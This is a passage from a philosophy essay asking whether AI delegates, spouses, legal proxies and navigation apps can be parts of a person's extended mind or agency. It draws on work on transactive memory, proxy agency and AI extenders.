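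Rupert says that if both views explain the same behaviour, we should prefer the embedded one, because we should not overturn a workable picture of the mind without some gain. This appeal to conservatism is a little different from preferring the simpler explanation, as Clark and Chalmers did with Otto's walk. Conservatism can break a tie between the two views, but it doesn't show that the extended view is false, and someone who finds that view more illuminating will deny that there is a tie.

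### A test from the study of mechanisms

Some philosophers of science hope to find the boundary by experiment. Miłkowski, Clowes and colleagues (2018), in *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms*, explain a test devised by Carl Craver. On this test, a component belongs to a mechanism if it meets three conditions:

1. The component is part of the mechanism.
2. Some change to what the component does changes what the whole does.
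3. Some change to what the whole does changes what the component does.

The second and third conditions are together called mutual manipulability. Miłkowski and colleagues apply this test to a pair of scissors. Moving the fingers moves the blades, but the blades hardly change what the fingers do, so the fingers are an outside influence on the scissors and not a component of them.

Joan's AI delegate does well on the second and third conditions. Suppose it handles her mail. If she tells it to be brief, her correspondence becomes curt. If a new job changes the subject of her correspondence, the delegate starts looking up different things and writing different replies.

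However, this test probably doesn't settle anything, because its first condition requires the component to be a part already, which is what the two sides dispute about Otto's notebook. Without that condition, the other two hold for many ordinary cases of two-way coupling, including the thermostat strip and the room. The test would then rely on the inference from coupling to being a part, which Adams and Aizawa reject.

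The result also depends on which mechanism we ask about. Miłkowski and colleagues stress that a mechanism is always a mechanism of some phenomenon, so we must choose the phenomenon before looking for its parts. If it is the exchange of letters between Joan and her sister, the delegate is a component, but so is the sister, since changing how she writes changes the exchange and vice versa. Nobody would conclude that the sister is part of Joan. If the phenomenon is how Joan decides what to say, the delegate may not be involved on a day when Joan dictates every word. The test can help show how mail gets answered, but not which of the things that help answer it are part of Joan.

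Miłkowski and colleagues would probably not be troubled by this. They think researchers do better to build detailed models of how brains, bodies and tools interact than to argue over whether a tool is a proper part of the mind. That may well be good advice for psychology, but it leaves open whether Joan's delegate is part of her.

### From "is it thinking?" to "whose thinking is it?"

One night, while Joan sleeps, an old friend writes to ask whether she will speak at a charity lunch on the 14th. The delegate sees from her calendar that she will be abroad. It also reads in its memory file that she hates to refuse this friend outright, so it uses a permission she gave it in the spring to send an apology and suggest a date in May.

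Asking why the delegate thought the 14th was impossible would not be absurd. The question might turn out to be a loose way of talking, but unlike the question about the pencil, it has a sensible answer. The delegate weakens the part of Adams and Aizawa's case that relied on how little tools can do. To support their claim that brains process information in a special way, they observed that brains can process language and recognise faces, while devices such as DVD players, personal computers and mobile phones cannot. But a program that reads and answers a letter clearly does process language.

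They can still say it does so on different principles. In another of their examples, a light beam and a watchful person can both detect someone standing under a garage door, but seeing is a different process from a beam being broken. This is a fair point, but they now have to identify how the principles differ, because they can no longer rely on the difference in ability.

It is less clear whether the delegate has underived content. The words in its email to the friend get their meaning by convention, as Joan's would. But between reading the friend's letter and answering it, the program passes through many internal states. Adams and Aizawa argue that brain states don't get their meanings by convention, because nobody can pick out a particular pattern of firing neurons and agree on what it will mean. Nobody did this for a language model's internal states either, since training produced them.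 One could object that the model learned from text that people had already given meaning. But if the need for someone to invent Euler circles is only a historical fact, perhaps the need for someone to write the training text is too.

So two of Adams and Aizawa's arguments clearly rule out that a pencil thinks, but they don't rule out that a delegate does. That doesn't show that the delegate thinks, because states that nobody assigned a meaning to may have none.

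Suppose, then, that the delegate does think. This would make it a better candidate for being part of a mind, but that mind might not be Joan's. With the pencil, the mathematician was the only thinker. Here the thinking might belong to Joan, to the delegate or to some larger system that includes them both. Miłkowski and colleagues describe Edwin Hutchins's study of an airliner's cockpit, in which the pilots and their instruments together remember the speeds for the flight. Hutchins attributes this memory to the cockpit and says that it does not consist mainly of the pilots' own memories. Someone who accepted that description could say that Joan and her delegate together handle the mail, without saying that all the thinking is hers.

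The fallacy is therefore easier to commit with a delegate than with a pencil, because the delegate may itself be cognitive. Adams and Aizawa discuss a similar case between two people. John spills a beer in a bar and wonders aloud whether there is a towel behind the counter, and Nicole fetches one. The psychologist Raymond Gibbs took such exchanges to show that intentions can be spread across several people. Adams and Aizawa reply that one person's words can cause another to form an intention that is still entirely the second person's. Similarly, Joan's dislike of refusing her friend may explain why the delegate offered a date in May, but that doesn't make the delegate's choice part of Joan's thinking.

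Clark's defence of the notebook doesn't help much here. He argued that the entries take part in a process with underived content when Otto reads them, and Joan's memory file can qualify in the same way when she looks something up in it. The overnight reply can't qualify this way, because she read neither the friend's letter nor the answer, and her brain contributed nothing that night to working out that she was busy on the 14th. A defender can point out that much of what goes on in Joan's brain also happens without her noticing, but we already have reason to call those processes hers, and we are still looking for a reason to say the same of the delegate's.

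The worry about spread is also greater with the delegate. The directory operator could tell Otto one telephone number at a time, while the delegate can report anything in Joan's inbox. If she consults it all day and believes what it tells her, then by the first three conditions she would seem to believe the contents of thousands of messages she has never opened, including the price of hydrangeas in a garden centre's newsletter. A defender needs to require past endorsement, or something like it, to avoid that result. But this requirement would exclude much of what makes the delegate more useful than a notebook, since the delegate is most useful for dealing with things Joan has not looked at.

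### A week without the delegate

Now suppose the delegate is unavailable for a week. By Wednesday, Joan has 200 unread messages. She misses the deadline for a refund, and when her accountant rings about an invoice, she can't say what she agreed to because the delegate had settled it. She slowly answers the most urgent messages herself.

Her ability to deal with her mail has clearly dropped, as Clark and Chalmers would predict. The drop proves that the delegate was making a difference and gives some idea of how large. But her ability would also have dropped if her broadband had failed, and nobody thinks the cable in the street was part of her mind. Rupert discusses Daniel Dennett's case of elderly people who can look after themselves at home but not in an institution, because familiar objects at home remind them what to do next. Dennett says that moving them separates them from large parts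 of their minds. Rupert replies that losing the reminders would explain the decline equally well if they were only aids, and a drop in ability can't show which description is right.

If Joan had managed well without the pencil, that would do little to show that it wasn't part of her either. People who donate a kidney often live much as they did before, even though the kidney was part of them.

The unread messages show that she has lost some labour, which a temporary assistant could replace. Her ignorance about the invoice is more like Otto's position without his notebook, and the extended view is most plausible here. But if she never knew what the delegate had agreed, she has lost access to a record of something done for her rather than a memory.

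She may also find that she can no longer write a tactful refusal, though she used to do it easily. That loss of skill would be a change in Joan herself. Rupert allows that people who rely on written records may come to have weaker memories, and Bobrow and Bower's experiment suggests one way a delegate could have a similar effect. The people who composed the sentences remembered them best. Joan at most reads the letters her delegate composes, so she may well remember less of what they say. If so, the week shows that the delegate has changed her, but not that it is part of her, since other people and tools can change someone too.

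We could also reverse the experiment by leaving the delegate in place and sending Joan on holiday for a week without her phone. The delegate would go on declining invitations and chasing refunds, while a pencil would lie on the desk until she came back. This doesn't quite prove that the delegate is separate from her, because a kidney can also be kept working for a time outside the body. But a human secretary would carry on in her absence too. A week without the secretary would also leave Joan with much the same backlog and awkward call from her accountant as a week without the delegate, and that would be no reason to think the secretary was part of her.

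## The spouse and the secretary: delegates who have aims of their own

Clark and Chalmers leave room for the idea that Joan's secretary is part of her, though most people would deny it. After arguing that a notebook can hold Otto's beliefs, they ask whether other thinkers could do so too, and "see no reason why not, in principle". In an unusually interdependent couple, one partner's beliefs might do for the other what the notebook does for Otto. A waiter might hold a regular customer's beliefs about her favourite meals, and a secretary, an accountant or a collaborator might hold beliefs of other kinds. A high degree of trust, reliance and accessibility is central, and a relationship may have this in only one area of life.

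"The Extended Mind" gives one real example, from a newspaper article about John Wooden, a retired basketball coach. He and his wife Nell attended 36 consecutive Final Fours, the closing rounds of the American college championship. He rarely remembered a name and she rarely forgot one, so in the crowded lobbies she recognised people for him.

These cases concern what someone believes or perhaps wants, not what she does, so they establish less than they may seem to. Even if John's belief that the man by the lift was called Bill were held by his wife Nell, it wouldn't follow that John had greeted Bill when Nell did. Gertler's robot raised the same problem, since it could hold some of Otto's beliefs without its movements being his acts.

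### A memory that can refuse

Even as a claim about belief, the case is harder to make for Nell than for Otto's notebook, because she decides what to tell. Suppose she knows Bill's name but dislikes him, and tells her husband, John, that she can't place the man. A notebook can contain mistakes, but it can't withhold an entry out of dislike. It is unclear what John believed before he asked her, because Nell remembered the name but wouldn't have told him. Otto could consult his entry whenever he needed it, whereas John depends on both Nell's memory and her willingness to share it.

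Clark and Chalmers could reply, as they did about the thief who might take Otto's notebook, that Nell's husband can rely on her completely if she never actually holds a name back. This is a good reply to anyone worried about how often spouses lie. But even when Nell tells the truth, she does so for her own reasons, such as affection or wanting to leave the lobby. Her husband therefore needs her agreement to get the name, while Inga can remember where the museum is without anyone's agreement.

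So Nell is cooperating with her husband, in the ordinary sense. That doesn't quite rule out extension, because a defender could say that the stored belief belongs to both of them and only the decision to speak is hers. Clark and Chalmers suggest that some social activity may be less like communication than like thought, and in a marriage where a raised eyebrow is enough to get a name, "asking" and "telling" may sound too formal. But the defender still has to explain what it adds to say that the belief was John's, when we can already say that Nell knew the name and told him.

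The accountant is a weaker case. Much of what he tells Joan about her taxes he has worked out himself, and she never knew it before, so she could not have endorsed it in the past. The same was true of the telephone numbers Otto got from the operator.

Clark and Chalmers remark in passing that their waiter example might even be a case of extended desire, meaning that what the customer wants, and not just what she believes, could be partly in the waiter's head. Suppose she always has the lamb, but no longer thinks about it and just asks for the usual. One evening the waiter misremembers and brings trout. The reasoning that gave Twin Otto a false belief about the street would imply that the customer wanted trout. It seems more natural to say that she wanted lamb and got the wrong dish.

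A defender could reply that if she has forgotten what she usually eats, and is delighted when the waiter proposes trout, then nothing in her own head favours the lamb. But then his suggestion has given her a new desire rather than stored an old one. The waiter's own aims also matter, because he may have a lot of trout to sell.

### How couples divide remembering

Psychologists have studied arrangements like the Woodens' as transactive memory, a theory Daniel Wegner developed. People who live together come to share the work of storing and retrieving information, so one may keep track of birthdays and the other of the car. On this theory, it is more accurate to treat the partners as a single system than as independent individuals, according to *Ageing Together*, a study of memory in long-married couples. Hewitt and Roberts (2015), in *Transactive memory systems scale for couples*, tested a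 questionnaire on 397 people in relationships. The answers fitted three components, which are roughly that the partners know different things (specialisation), trust each other's knowledge (credibility) and work together smoothly (coordination). Credibility and coordination resemble the trust and accessibility that Clark and Chalmers ask for.

It is not obvious that couples remember better together. Two people usually recall more than one, so a fair test compares what a pair recalls together with the combined answers of the same two people working separately, counting duplicates once. By that standard, strangers usually do worse together than apart, probably in part because each disrupts the other's way of searching memory.

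Barnier, Harris and colleagues (2018), in *Collaborative Facilitation in Older Couples*, made this comparison with 39 Australian couples who had been married for 49 years on average. The researchers tested each husband and wife at home, in separate rooms. Each spouse tried to learn a list of 24 words, named as many European countries as possible in two minutes, and did the same for the couple's mutual friends, giving first and last names. A week later, each couple did similar tasks together.

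On their first attempt at the word list, couples recalled 11.9 words together, fewer than the 13.8 they had recalled separately when their answers were pooled. By the fourth attempt the difference had gone. Couples did better together when naming countries (29.8 against 26.6) and friends (47.6 against 30.9). On average, a couple working together named at least 16.7 friends whom neither partner had named alone.

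These figures probably overstate the gain. The researchers gave couples four minutes together to match the two minutes each partner had alone, but this doubled their total thinking time, because both partners could think for all four minutes. Everyone also worked alone first, so more names could come to mind in the week before the joint tasks. The word list had no such time limit, and couples never did better on it together than apart.

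When the researchers retested 32 of the couples two years later, those who had gained most from working together tended to do so again. This is some evidence that couples differ in how well they collaborate. But the researchers measured both gains against the same solo session, so a couple who happened to do poorly in that session would look like good collaborators both times.

The couples' methods are more informative about extension than their scores. On the friends task, couples who used more strategies for searching their memories, such as "Let's start with my work people and then we'll do yours", gained more. Scores on a questionnaire about intimacy did not predict the gain, but most of the couples scored high, which may have made a connection hard to detect. When one partner proposes where to start and the other takes up the proposal, they are doing something that nobody does with a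 notebook. Otto gets out of his notebook only what he put into it, whereas these couples seem to have prompted each other to remember extra names.

Barnier and colleagues also cite research on people with Alzheimer's disease, who recalled more about their own lives when their spouses prompted them. These people are the nearest thing to a real Otto, but at least some of the details must still have been in their own memories. Their spouses helped them retrieve those details rather than storing them, as Otto's notebook does.

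The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, suggests that shared memory might explain why, when one member of an older couple declines mentally, the other soon follows. But the second decline could have other causes, since couples also share meals, habits and worries, and caring for a confused spouse is exhausting. Even if losing a partner's memory does damage one's own, that shows only that one depends on the partner, and in the pencil example dependence wasn't enough to make something part of a person.

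If the theory of transactive memory is right, the couple remembers as a unit. Like Hutchins's claim about the cockpit, this is a claim about the whole system, and it doesn't imply that the wife's knowledge is in her husband's mind. If his reliance on her were enough to put her knowledge in his mind, her reliance on him would put his knowledge in hers, and each mind would contain part of the other. This is logically possible, but the experiments give no reason to prefer it to the simpler description that two people have become good at remembering together.

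### Acting through someone else

One person's act can count as another's without extending anyone's self. Ludwig (2017), in *Proxy Agency*, begins with things that can perform their function only because people accept them as performing it. A piece of wood is the king in a chess game because both players treat it as the king, and a salt cellar would do as well if they agreed on it. A $20 bill works the same way. Ludwig calls this kind of function a status function. He calls it a status role when it is given to someone who accepts it and has to use her own agency to perform it, as a judge or a senator does.

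A proxy holds such a role. Her principal authorises her to do certain things, and the people she deals with accept that her doing them counts as the principal doing something. Both are necessary. A spokesperson can't announce anything for Joan if Joan hasn't appointed her, or if the audience doesn't recognise her as Joan's spokesperson.

Ludwig points out that we often use different verbs for a proxy and the person they represent. When an attorney handles a house sale, we say that the attorney signs the papers and the owner sells the house. Some verbs don't allow a proxy, because they require the person to do the thing directly. Joan can't butter her bread by having someone else butter it. Similarly, citizens don't vote on a bill when their representatives do, although they have a part in making the law.

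A principal can also act through an authorised delegate without knowing exactly what she is doing. If Ludwig lets someone manage his investments as she sees fit, he counts as buying and selling shares. He intentionally handles his investments through her, but he doesn't intentionally make the particular trades, which he may not have heard about. If a court appoints a guardian to manage a child's assets, the guardian acts in the child's name, but the child has authorised nobody. Ludwig concludes that the guardian is not a proxy, and we don't say that the child is buying and selling.

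In *Proxy Assertion*, Ludwig says that a spokesperson lets someone represent himself roughly as if he were embodied in her. This is only a comparison, and it is as close as the account comes to extension. Nothing in the account requires the spokesperson's thoughts to be among her principal's.

In *Proxy Responsibility*, Garcia-Godinez (2026) builds on Ludwig and holds that an act by proxy consists of two events, the principal's authorisation and the proxy's execution. He insists that the proxy is an autonomous agent and not the principal's instrument. When an estate agent sells someone's house, the owner's instruction and the agent's work are both parts of the sale, but neither person is part of the other.

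### Selling Joan's house

Agency is the legal version of this arrangement. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), drawn from an influential summary of American law, defines it as a relationship in which one person agrees that another shall act on her behalf and subject to her control, and the other consents.

Suppose Joan is spending the winter abroad. She signs a power of attorney that lets Ruth, a lawyer, sell Joan's house for at least $400,000. One buyer offers $415,000 but has to sell his own flat first. Another offers $410,000 in cash. Ruth prefers the cash offer and signs the contract while Joan is asleep.

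Joan decided to sell her house and set the lowest price, and Ruth chose the buyer and the final price. Ruth signed the contract, and that made it true that Joan had sold the house. On Ludwig's account, Joan sold it intentionally, but she did not intentionally sell it to this buyer for $410,000. The contract obliges Joan to hand over the house, although she has never seen the buyer's name.

Blame depends on what each woman knew. If both knew that the cellar floods and neither told the buyer, Garcia-Godinez would hold both accountable. If Joan had a good excuse for not knowing, she could escape blame. Whether or not she is at fault, he thinks she would normally have to compensate the buyer, as long as Ruth acted within her authority.

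Ruth's authority depends partly on how she understands Joan. Under the Restatement rule reproduced in Open Casebook, an agent has actual authority to do what her principal's instructions state or imply, as the agent reasonably understands those instructions and the principal's objectives. If Joan's emails had made it clear that she needed the money by March, Ruth would have had good reason to think that Joan would rather have the cash, but she would still have been interpreting another person's wishes.

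Suppose that, the day before the signing, Joan rings to say that Ruth must not accept less than $420,000. Ruth signs at $410,000 anyway. She no longer has actual authority for this sale, but the buyer has read the power of attorney, which still gives the minimum as $400,000, and he knows nothing of the call. He reasonably believes that Ruth may sell at this price, and he believes it because of something Joan did. The American Law Institute calls this apparent authority, and it can bind Joan to the sale she had forbidden. Even revoking Ruth's authority altogether might not have protected Joan. Revocation takes effect between the two women once Ruth has notice of it, but apparent authority lasts as long as the buyer can reasonably believe that Ruth is authorized to sell.

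Garcia-Godinez holds that when a proxy exceeds her authority, she is the author of the act and the principal is not, though the principal may still be liable, for example for poor supervision. On that view, the forbidden sale may bind Joan without being her act. Attributing an act to someone can therefore mean either that it commits her or that she is its author. The law has a reason to hold Joan to the sale, whether or not it expresses anything about her, because buyers need to be able to rely on signed papers.

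The law also imposes duties on Ruth that would make little sense if she were part of Joan. She must act loyally for Joan's benefit and obey her lawful instructions. She may not take a payment from the buyer, use Joan's confidential information for her own purposes or, without Joan's informed consent, buy the house herself. Such rules exist because Ruth has interests of her own, which could pull her away from Joan's. Nobody imposes a duty of loyalty on a hand. (Garcia-Godinez denies that a proxy must always act in her principal's best interests, so he regards the legal definition as a poor fit for proxies in general. But he treats the two as separate agents as firmly as the law does.)

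### What an extension claim would have to add

Joan could meet Ruth for the first time on Monday morning and sign the power of attorney, and Ruth could have sold Joan's house by lunchtime. It would be very odd to say that Ruth had become part of Joan's mind in those few hours. Nell Wooden, on the other hand, could have supplied her husband with names for decades without gaining any authority to sell his car, because he would have had to grant that authority through something he said or did. Someone can have legal authority to act for a person without being part of that person's mind, and the reverse is also possible, so showing that a delegate's acts bind her principal does nothing to show that the delegate is part of the principal.

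A secretary's authority to sign Joan's letters doesn't show whether she is part of Joan or separate from her. She might have that authority and also, as Clark and Chalmers suggest, hold some of Joan's beliefs. But anyone who claims that the secretary's acts literally extend Joan's agency must also show that when the secretary decides how to answer a letter, her deciding is part of Joan's deciding.

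A good match between their aims would not be enough. Ruth may have known exactly what Joan would want and chosen it for that reason, as a good lawyer would. But Joan's wishes reached the contract only because Ruth decided to go along with them, and the phone call about the $420,000 shows that Ruth could decide otherwise. The defender would have to explain why this decision doesn't mark the boundary between two agents, and why the larger system is Joan and not a partnership of two people. The research on couples left that second question unanswered.

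An AI delegate may avoid the first of these problems. It has no brother who would like the house, and if it has no reasons of its own for helping Joan, her wishes can take effect without a second person's agreement. That would make it a better candidate for extension than any human secretary. Without a will of its own, though, it could not be Joan's proxy, because Ludwig and Garcia-Godinez both require a proxy to accept her role and exercise her own agency in it. If it had enough of a will to meet that requirement, it would face the same objection as Nell.

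Joan could still sell things through her software. An object can have a status function without accepting it, as the king in chess does, and people could similarly agree that a message from the software completes a sale. The message would then commit Joan in roughly the way her signature does, without the software being her proxy or a part of her.

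## The navigation app: AI that extends a person without acting alone

An AI extender is an AI tool that carries out part of its user's thinking but doesn't act on its own. *AI-Extended Moral Agency?* (Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a taxi driver who uses an AI navigation app whenever she drives. She watches the app instead of the street signs and doesn't question its directions as long as the trip seems to be going well. With the app, she has become very good at getting around the city, and she may drive more safely because it shows her the speed limits, but she could hardly find her way without it.

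The app is a better candidate for being part of a person than a secretary, because the driver doesn't need its consent and the taxi moves only when she drives it. It also satisfies three of the conditions that Otto's notebook meets, since she uses it constantly, gets directions from it easily and believes them automatically. But she can't have endorsed a route in the past if the app worked it out ten seconds ago, so the argument from Otto's memory doesn't directly apply to the app.

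### What counts as an extender

The term comes from Hernández-Orallo and Vold's *AI Extenders* (2019), which defines a cognitive extender as something outside a person, either physical or software, that is coupled to her and enables or improves her thinking. Without it, she loses all of the benefit, and she can end up worse off than if she had never used it, because skills fade. This happens to the taxi driver if she once knew the city well and has since forgotten it. Hernández-Orallo and Vold write A[E] for a person A extended by a tool E, and A[∅] for the same person without the tool. They point out that when skills have faded, it is A[∅] who is unsafe.

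This definition excludes a drug that sharpens attention and a rule of thumb that the driver has memorised, because both work inside the head. It includes the sun, for someone who navigates by it. The fact that the driver would lose a benefit without the app can't make the app part of the driver, any more than a similar loss made the broadband cable part of Joan. The definition therefore depends heavily on the word "coupled", and Hernández-Orallo and Vold accept that its boundaries are sometimes blurry.

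Hernández-Orallo and Vold also think that the parity principle fails for tools that do what no brain could do. This may concede too much, since if a driver's brain could sense traffic jams on the other side of town, we would surely count that as part of her mind. Other defenders of the extended mind, such as Richard Menary and John Sutton, don't need the comparison with a brain, because they hold that an outside resource can be part of someone's thinking by complementing what her brain does. Hernández-Orallo and Vold accept that extenders can go beyond the brain's functions, but they don't argue for it at length, and describing the driver as extended by writing A[E] doesn't show that she is.

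### A translator and her software

The notation distinguishes A[E] from three other relations between a person and a machine. A+E is a collective in which the two work together. A←E is a person whom the machine replaces or overrides. AE is a person who has learned to do what the machine does and no longer needs it.

Hernández-Orallo and Vold illustrate the differences with translation. Suppose a translator gives a program a whole novel and takes back the finished text. They call this externalisation, and if she would otherwise have translated the book herself, it is a case of A←E. If she studies the result and picks up elegant solutions that she can use unaided, she has internalised some of what the program does, which is AE. Or she might regularly use an interactive program, learning what to leave to it, noticing where it fails and correcting sentences that make no sense. This is A[E], and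 the translation may be much better than either could have produced alone.

The example doesn't include A+E, but in one version the translator would do the dialogue, the program would do the narration, and an editor would join the two. This book might also be better than either could have produced alone, so a better result doesn't distinguish extension from collaboration. Extension (A[E]) concerns what the translator can do as an individual, while collaboration (A+E) concerns what the pair can do. In a collaboration, the program need not change how she translates.

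The same software could appear in all four versions, so whether a program is an extender depends partly on how someone uses it. Joan's AI delegate can therefore change category within a morning. When she and the delegate word a difficult letter together, it is at least a candidate for A[E]. When it answers the next letter before she has read it, the relation for that letter is A←E, or A+E if she has divided the correspondence between them.

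### Why an extender has to lack autonomy

Hernández-Orallo and Vold say that the tool's lack of autonomy is "crucial to see this as an extension rather than a collaboration". They use "autonomous" for systems that perform tasks on their own, such as self-driving cars. If they are right, a delegate that acts while Joan sleeps is not extending her, even if it knows her well and serves her faithfully. In *Between Transparency and Intrusion in Smart Machines*, Wheeler similarly distinguishes autonomous AI, which normally operates independently of a human user, from other smart machines, such as many phone apps. Muse is a phone app too, but it is autonomous in this sense whenever it works unattended.

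The condition is more of an assumption than a conclusion. Hernández-Orallo and Vold add only that separating cognition from autonomy fits the idea of "cognition as a service", in which a program supplies abilities such as translation for others to use. Their own examples don't easily fit the condition. They say a parent can extend a child, although parents are plainly autonomous. Their list of what AI extenders might do includes replying to email and telling an employee in the best possible way that he is fired.

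It is also unclear what kind of autonomy should disqualify a tool. Running without supervision can't be enough, because an experienced driver changes gear without attending to it, and the skill is still hers. The ability to act alone can't be enough either, because if the taxi had a self-driving mode that the driver never switched on, its map would still be just as much a part of her navigation.

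A more plausible version of the condition depends on what the tool decides on a particular occasion. When the app shows a left turn, the driver can go straight on if she sees that the road is flooded, so she can use her judgement at every junction. Joan has no chance to do this with an email that her delegate writes and sends overnight. On this reading, acting alone matters because it interrupts the coupling. The condition then follows from the requirement of close interaction and is a matter of degree. A delegate that consulted Joan at each step would come closer to extending her than one that reported in the morning.

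Another argument for the condition, which Hernández-Orallo and Vold don't give, is that it helps us tell who is extending whom. Their definition is not limited to human beings, and they say that other things, including humans, could extend an AI system. *ChatGPT, extended* describes Digital Andy, a language model that answers questions about the extended mind by looking things up in a store of Andy Clark's writings, and raises the question of whether the model is itself an extended system. If a delegate runs Joan's affairs all day and turns to her only for approvals, which she gives by reflex, the two are closely coupled, but the coupling doesn't show whether the delegate extends Joan or Joan extends the delegate. If an extender must lack autonomy, we can at least say that the one being extended is the one who decides what to do. Where both decide, as with John and Nell Wooden, neither is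 an extension of the other.

### Six people and their devices

The taxi driver's app affects how well she does something. Telakivi and colleagues ask whether an extender could also affect whether someone is a moral agent at all, meaning someone whom others can properly hold responsible. They adopt three conditions for being a moral agent: she can choose freely, she can deliberate about what she ought to do in light of moral reasons, and she is motivated and able to act on her deliberation. They describe six imaginary people, three of whom gain one of these capacities from a device and three of whom lose one.

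Technology affects Mari's and Reko's ability to choose freely in opposite ways. Mari has a borderline personality disorder so severe that she can't control her impulses well enough to choose freely. A shirt with wearable technology improves her impulse control and concentration, and she becomes a moral agent in managing her emotions. Reko starts out as a moral agent. He is busy with work, children and old friends, so he gets an assistant app that plans his tasks, suggests replies to messages and sometimes advises him to drop something. The app prompts him constantly, and after a while his daily choices come from it and he feels that he is no longer in charge of them.

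The cases of Riku and Jari differ in how a device affects their deliberation. Riku, who is autistic, wants to take other people's feelings into account but often can't tell that he has upset someone. A helmet that detects emotion from faces, movements and tone of voice lets him take those feelings into account. Jari buys a memory enhancer that sometimes misfires and gives him vivid images of events that never happened, and he begins to base his moral reasoning on those images.

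Lisa is depressed. She knows what she ought to do but can't motivate herself to start until a pump that monitors her moods releases chemicals that raise her endorphins and dopamine. Sari has always been conscientious and is tired of it, so she buys a device to take over demanding moral decisions. At first she behaves as well as ever with less effort. But the device's prompts don't feel like her own, and she loses the motivation to act on them.

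These examples are not equally convincing. Lisa's pump works at least partly as a drug, and Hernández-Orallo and Vold don't count drugs as extenders. Jari seems to be mistaken rather than incapable of deliberating. Telakivi and colleagues distinguish an excuse, such as an honest mistake, from an exemption, such as a serious mental disorder. If a dishonest friend had told Jari the same false stories, we might excuse what he did because of them, but we wouldn't usually doubt that he was a moral agent unless he was much more confused.

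Reko's case is the most important one for AI delegates, because his app never does anything alone. He sends every message himself and takes his children to every activity. The app meets the non-autonomy condition for an extender, yet A[E] has turned into A←E. So a tool doesn't extend someone's agency just because it can't act alone. Conversely, a delegate that claims a refund at Joan's request acts alone but replaces very little of her judgement.

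Telakivi and colleagues stipulate that the app manipulates Reko, so the example can't show how often such apps would manipulate people. Plenty of people follow a diary that someone else keeps for them and are no less free. The philosopher John Christman proposed a test that would help distinguish these cases. Roughly, a desire is someone's own if she could see how she came to have it without rejecting the process, and if she could have resisted it. Reko might pass while the app only reminds him about the dentist. He would fail if he would be dismayed to learn why he no longer sees his friends, or if he could no longer bring himself to ignore the prompts.

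### Parts of the thinking, parts of the agent

Telakivi and colleagues notice that we describe these people differently depending on whether the device helps or harms. We naturally say that the moral agent is Mari together with her helpful shirt, but we tend to say that Reko alone is the agent and that his harmful app is stopping him from acting as one, even though both devices are closely coupled to a person.

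Telakivi and colleagues explain this by saying that the parts of a cognitive system need not be parts of the agent. A cognitive system is whatever does some piece of thinking, so the taxi driver and her app may form one when they work out a route. An agent has the capacities for free choice, deliberation and motivated action, and Telakivi and colleagues identify her parts by asking what gives her those capacities. The shirt helps to give Mari one of them, whereas Reko already had all three and the app suppresses one.

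This describes our intuitions well, but it is a strange way to decide what is part of a person. Suppose Jari's false memories had come from brain damage instead. The damage would distort his deliberation just as much as the device did, but we would say his memory had become unreliable, not that something outside him was interfering with it. The rule would also make the navigation app part of the driver on days when it supported her agency and an outside influence on days when it undermined her agency.

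Telakivi and colleagues can reply that the damaged tissue is still part of Jari's body and of his memory system, and that they are asking only what makes him an agent. But then "part of the agent" means something like "contributes to someone being an agent", and many things do that without being part of anyone. For example, a good night's sleep might restore Mari's self-control too.

### An argument for keeping the agent inside the body

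Someone can accept that Otto's memory extends into his notebook but deny that Otto, as an agent, does. One argument for this is that an agent has to experience herself as the source of what she does, and her intentions have to be about something. Only a conscious being meets these requirements, and consciousness does not extend beyond the body. The last premise relies on Chalmers, who thinks that information is conscious only if it is directly available for controlling everything a person does. A route on the taxi driver's screen has to reach her eyes, then her visual cortex, and then the processes that control her behaviour, so it is available only indirectly. On this argument, the agent is the driver alone and does not include the app.

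That conclusion doesn't follow. Probably only some of the driver's brain is involved in consciousness, but nobody infers that the rest of her brain, or the hands she steers with, aren't part of the agent. An agent may need a conscious part without being conscious throughout. The premise about experience is also doubtful, because the driver can change gear without feeling that she is the source of the movement, and it is still her action.

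A related argument is that the self is a higher-level property of a physical system and takes up no space, so it makes little sense to say that it spreads into a notebook. But then it makes equally little sense to say that it stays inside the skin.

Practical examples suggest that any extended agent would need a person at its centre, who chose to take up the device and who answers for what happens. Suppose that Otto commits a crime and can remember it only by reading his notebook. We would punish Otto, not a combination of man and notebook. This may seem to support the narrower view, but it doesn't show that the notebook isn't part of Otto, because courts don't pass a separate sentence on a burglar's memory either, and his memory is part of him.

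Mirko Farina and Andrea Lavazza take the opposite view, arguing that once someone has consciously adopted a device and become deeply integrated with it, the device is part of the agent and no longer an outside threat to her autonomy. Neil Harbisson, who sees only in black and white, has an implant that turns colours into sounds, and he regards it as part of his body. Farina and Lavazza add that it would be unjust to hold someone fully responsible for failing at a task after she had suddenly lost the device she always used for it.

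They are right about the injustice, but the embedded view can explain it equally well. We wouldn't blame a driver for misreading a road sign just after someone had stolen her glasses, whether or not the glasses were part of her. Their claim about autonomy is harder to accept. Reko chose his app too. Calling it part of him would not give him back control of his week, because even an illness in a person's own brain can take away her choices.

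### Noller and the source of an AI's purposes

*Extended human agency* (Noller, 2024) defends an extended view of agency that doesn't rule out AI acting alone. Noller starts from Don Ihde's classification of the ways people relate to technology. Glasses change how a person perceives, and a thermometer gives her a reading to interpret. A computer can seem to be something other than her, while other machines run unnoticed in the background. Noller thinks none of these relations fits AI, because people are involved in how AI works in a way they aren't with a thermometer. Companies train it on text that people publish. He proposes a new category, the "extension relationship".

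Noller defines intelligence as the capacity to realise purposes, and he holds that an AI's purposes always come from outside it, from autonomous human beings. In his view, an AI extends human agency when people integrate it properly into their lives and it carries out purposes they have set. Noller (2025), in *4E cognition and the coevolution of human–AI interaction*, applies this account to language models and says that extended agency does not mean attributing autonomy to machines. He therefore asks where a system's purposes came from, whereas Hernández-Orallo and Vold ask whether it performs tasks on its own. A delegate that sends Joan's apology at three in the morning could pass Noller's test if she set the purpose it carries out.

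Human purposes are not always the principal's purposes. Millions of people wrote the text a language model was trained on, a company decided how it should behave, and Joan then gave it a job. This need not trouble Noller, who is interested in collective as well as individual agency, but it matters a great deal to whether the delegate extends Joan. He accepts in the later paper that the two can conflict. He cites Haraldsen's idea of "economic agency", which is that many digital systems serve corporate interests that diverge from those of their users, whereas older aids such as writing generally served the people who used them. A navigation app that sent the taxi driver past a chain's cafés because the chain had paid for it would serve a human purpose, but not hers. The conflict may be harder to notice when a delegate is searching for whatever scores best on some objective.

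Acting only on Joan's purposes isn't enough to make the delegate part of her. Ruth sold Joan's house because Joan wanted it sold, but Ruth remained a separate person. Noller's account explains how an AI can help people carry out their aims, but it doesn't distinguish an extension of a person from a faithful servant.

### Wheeler's retreat

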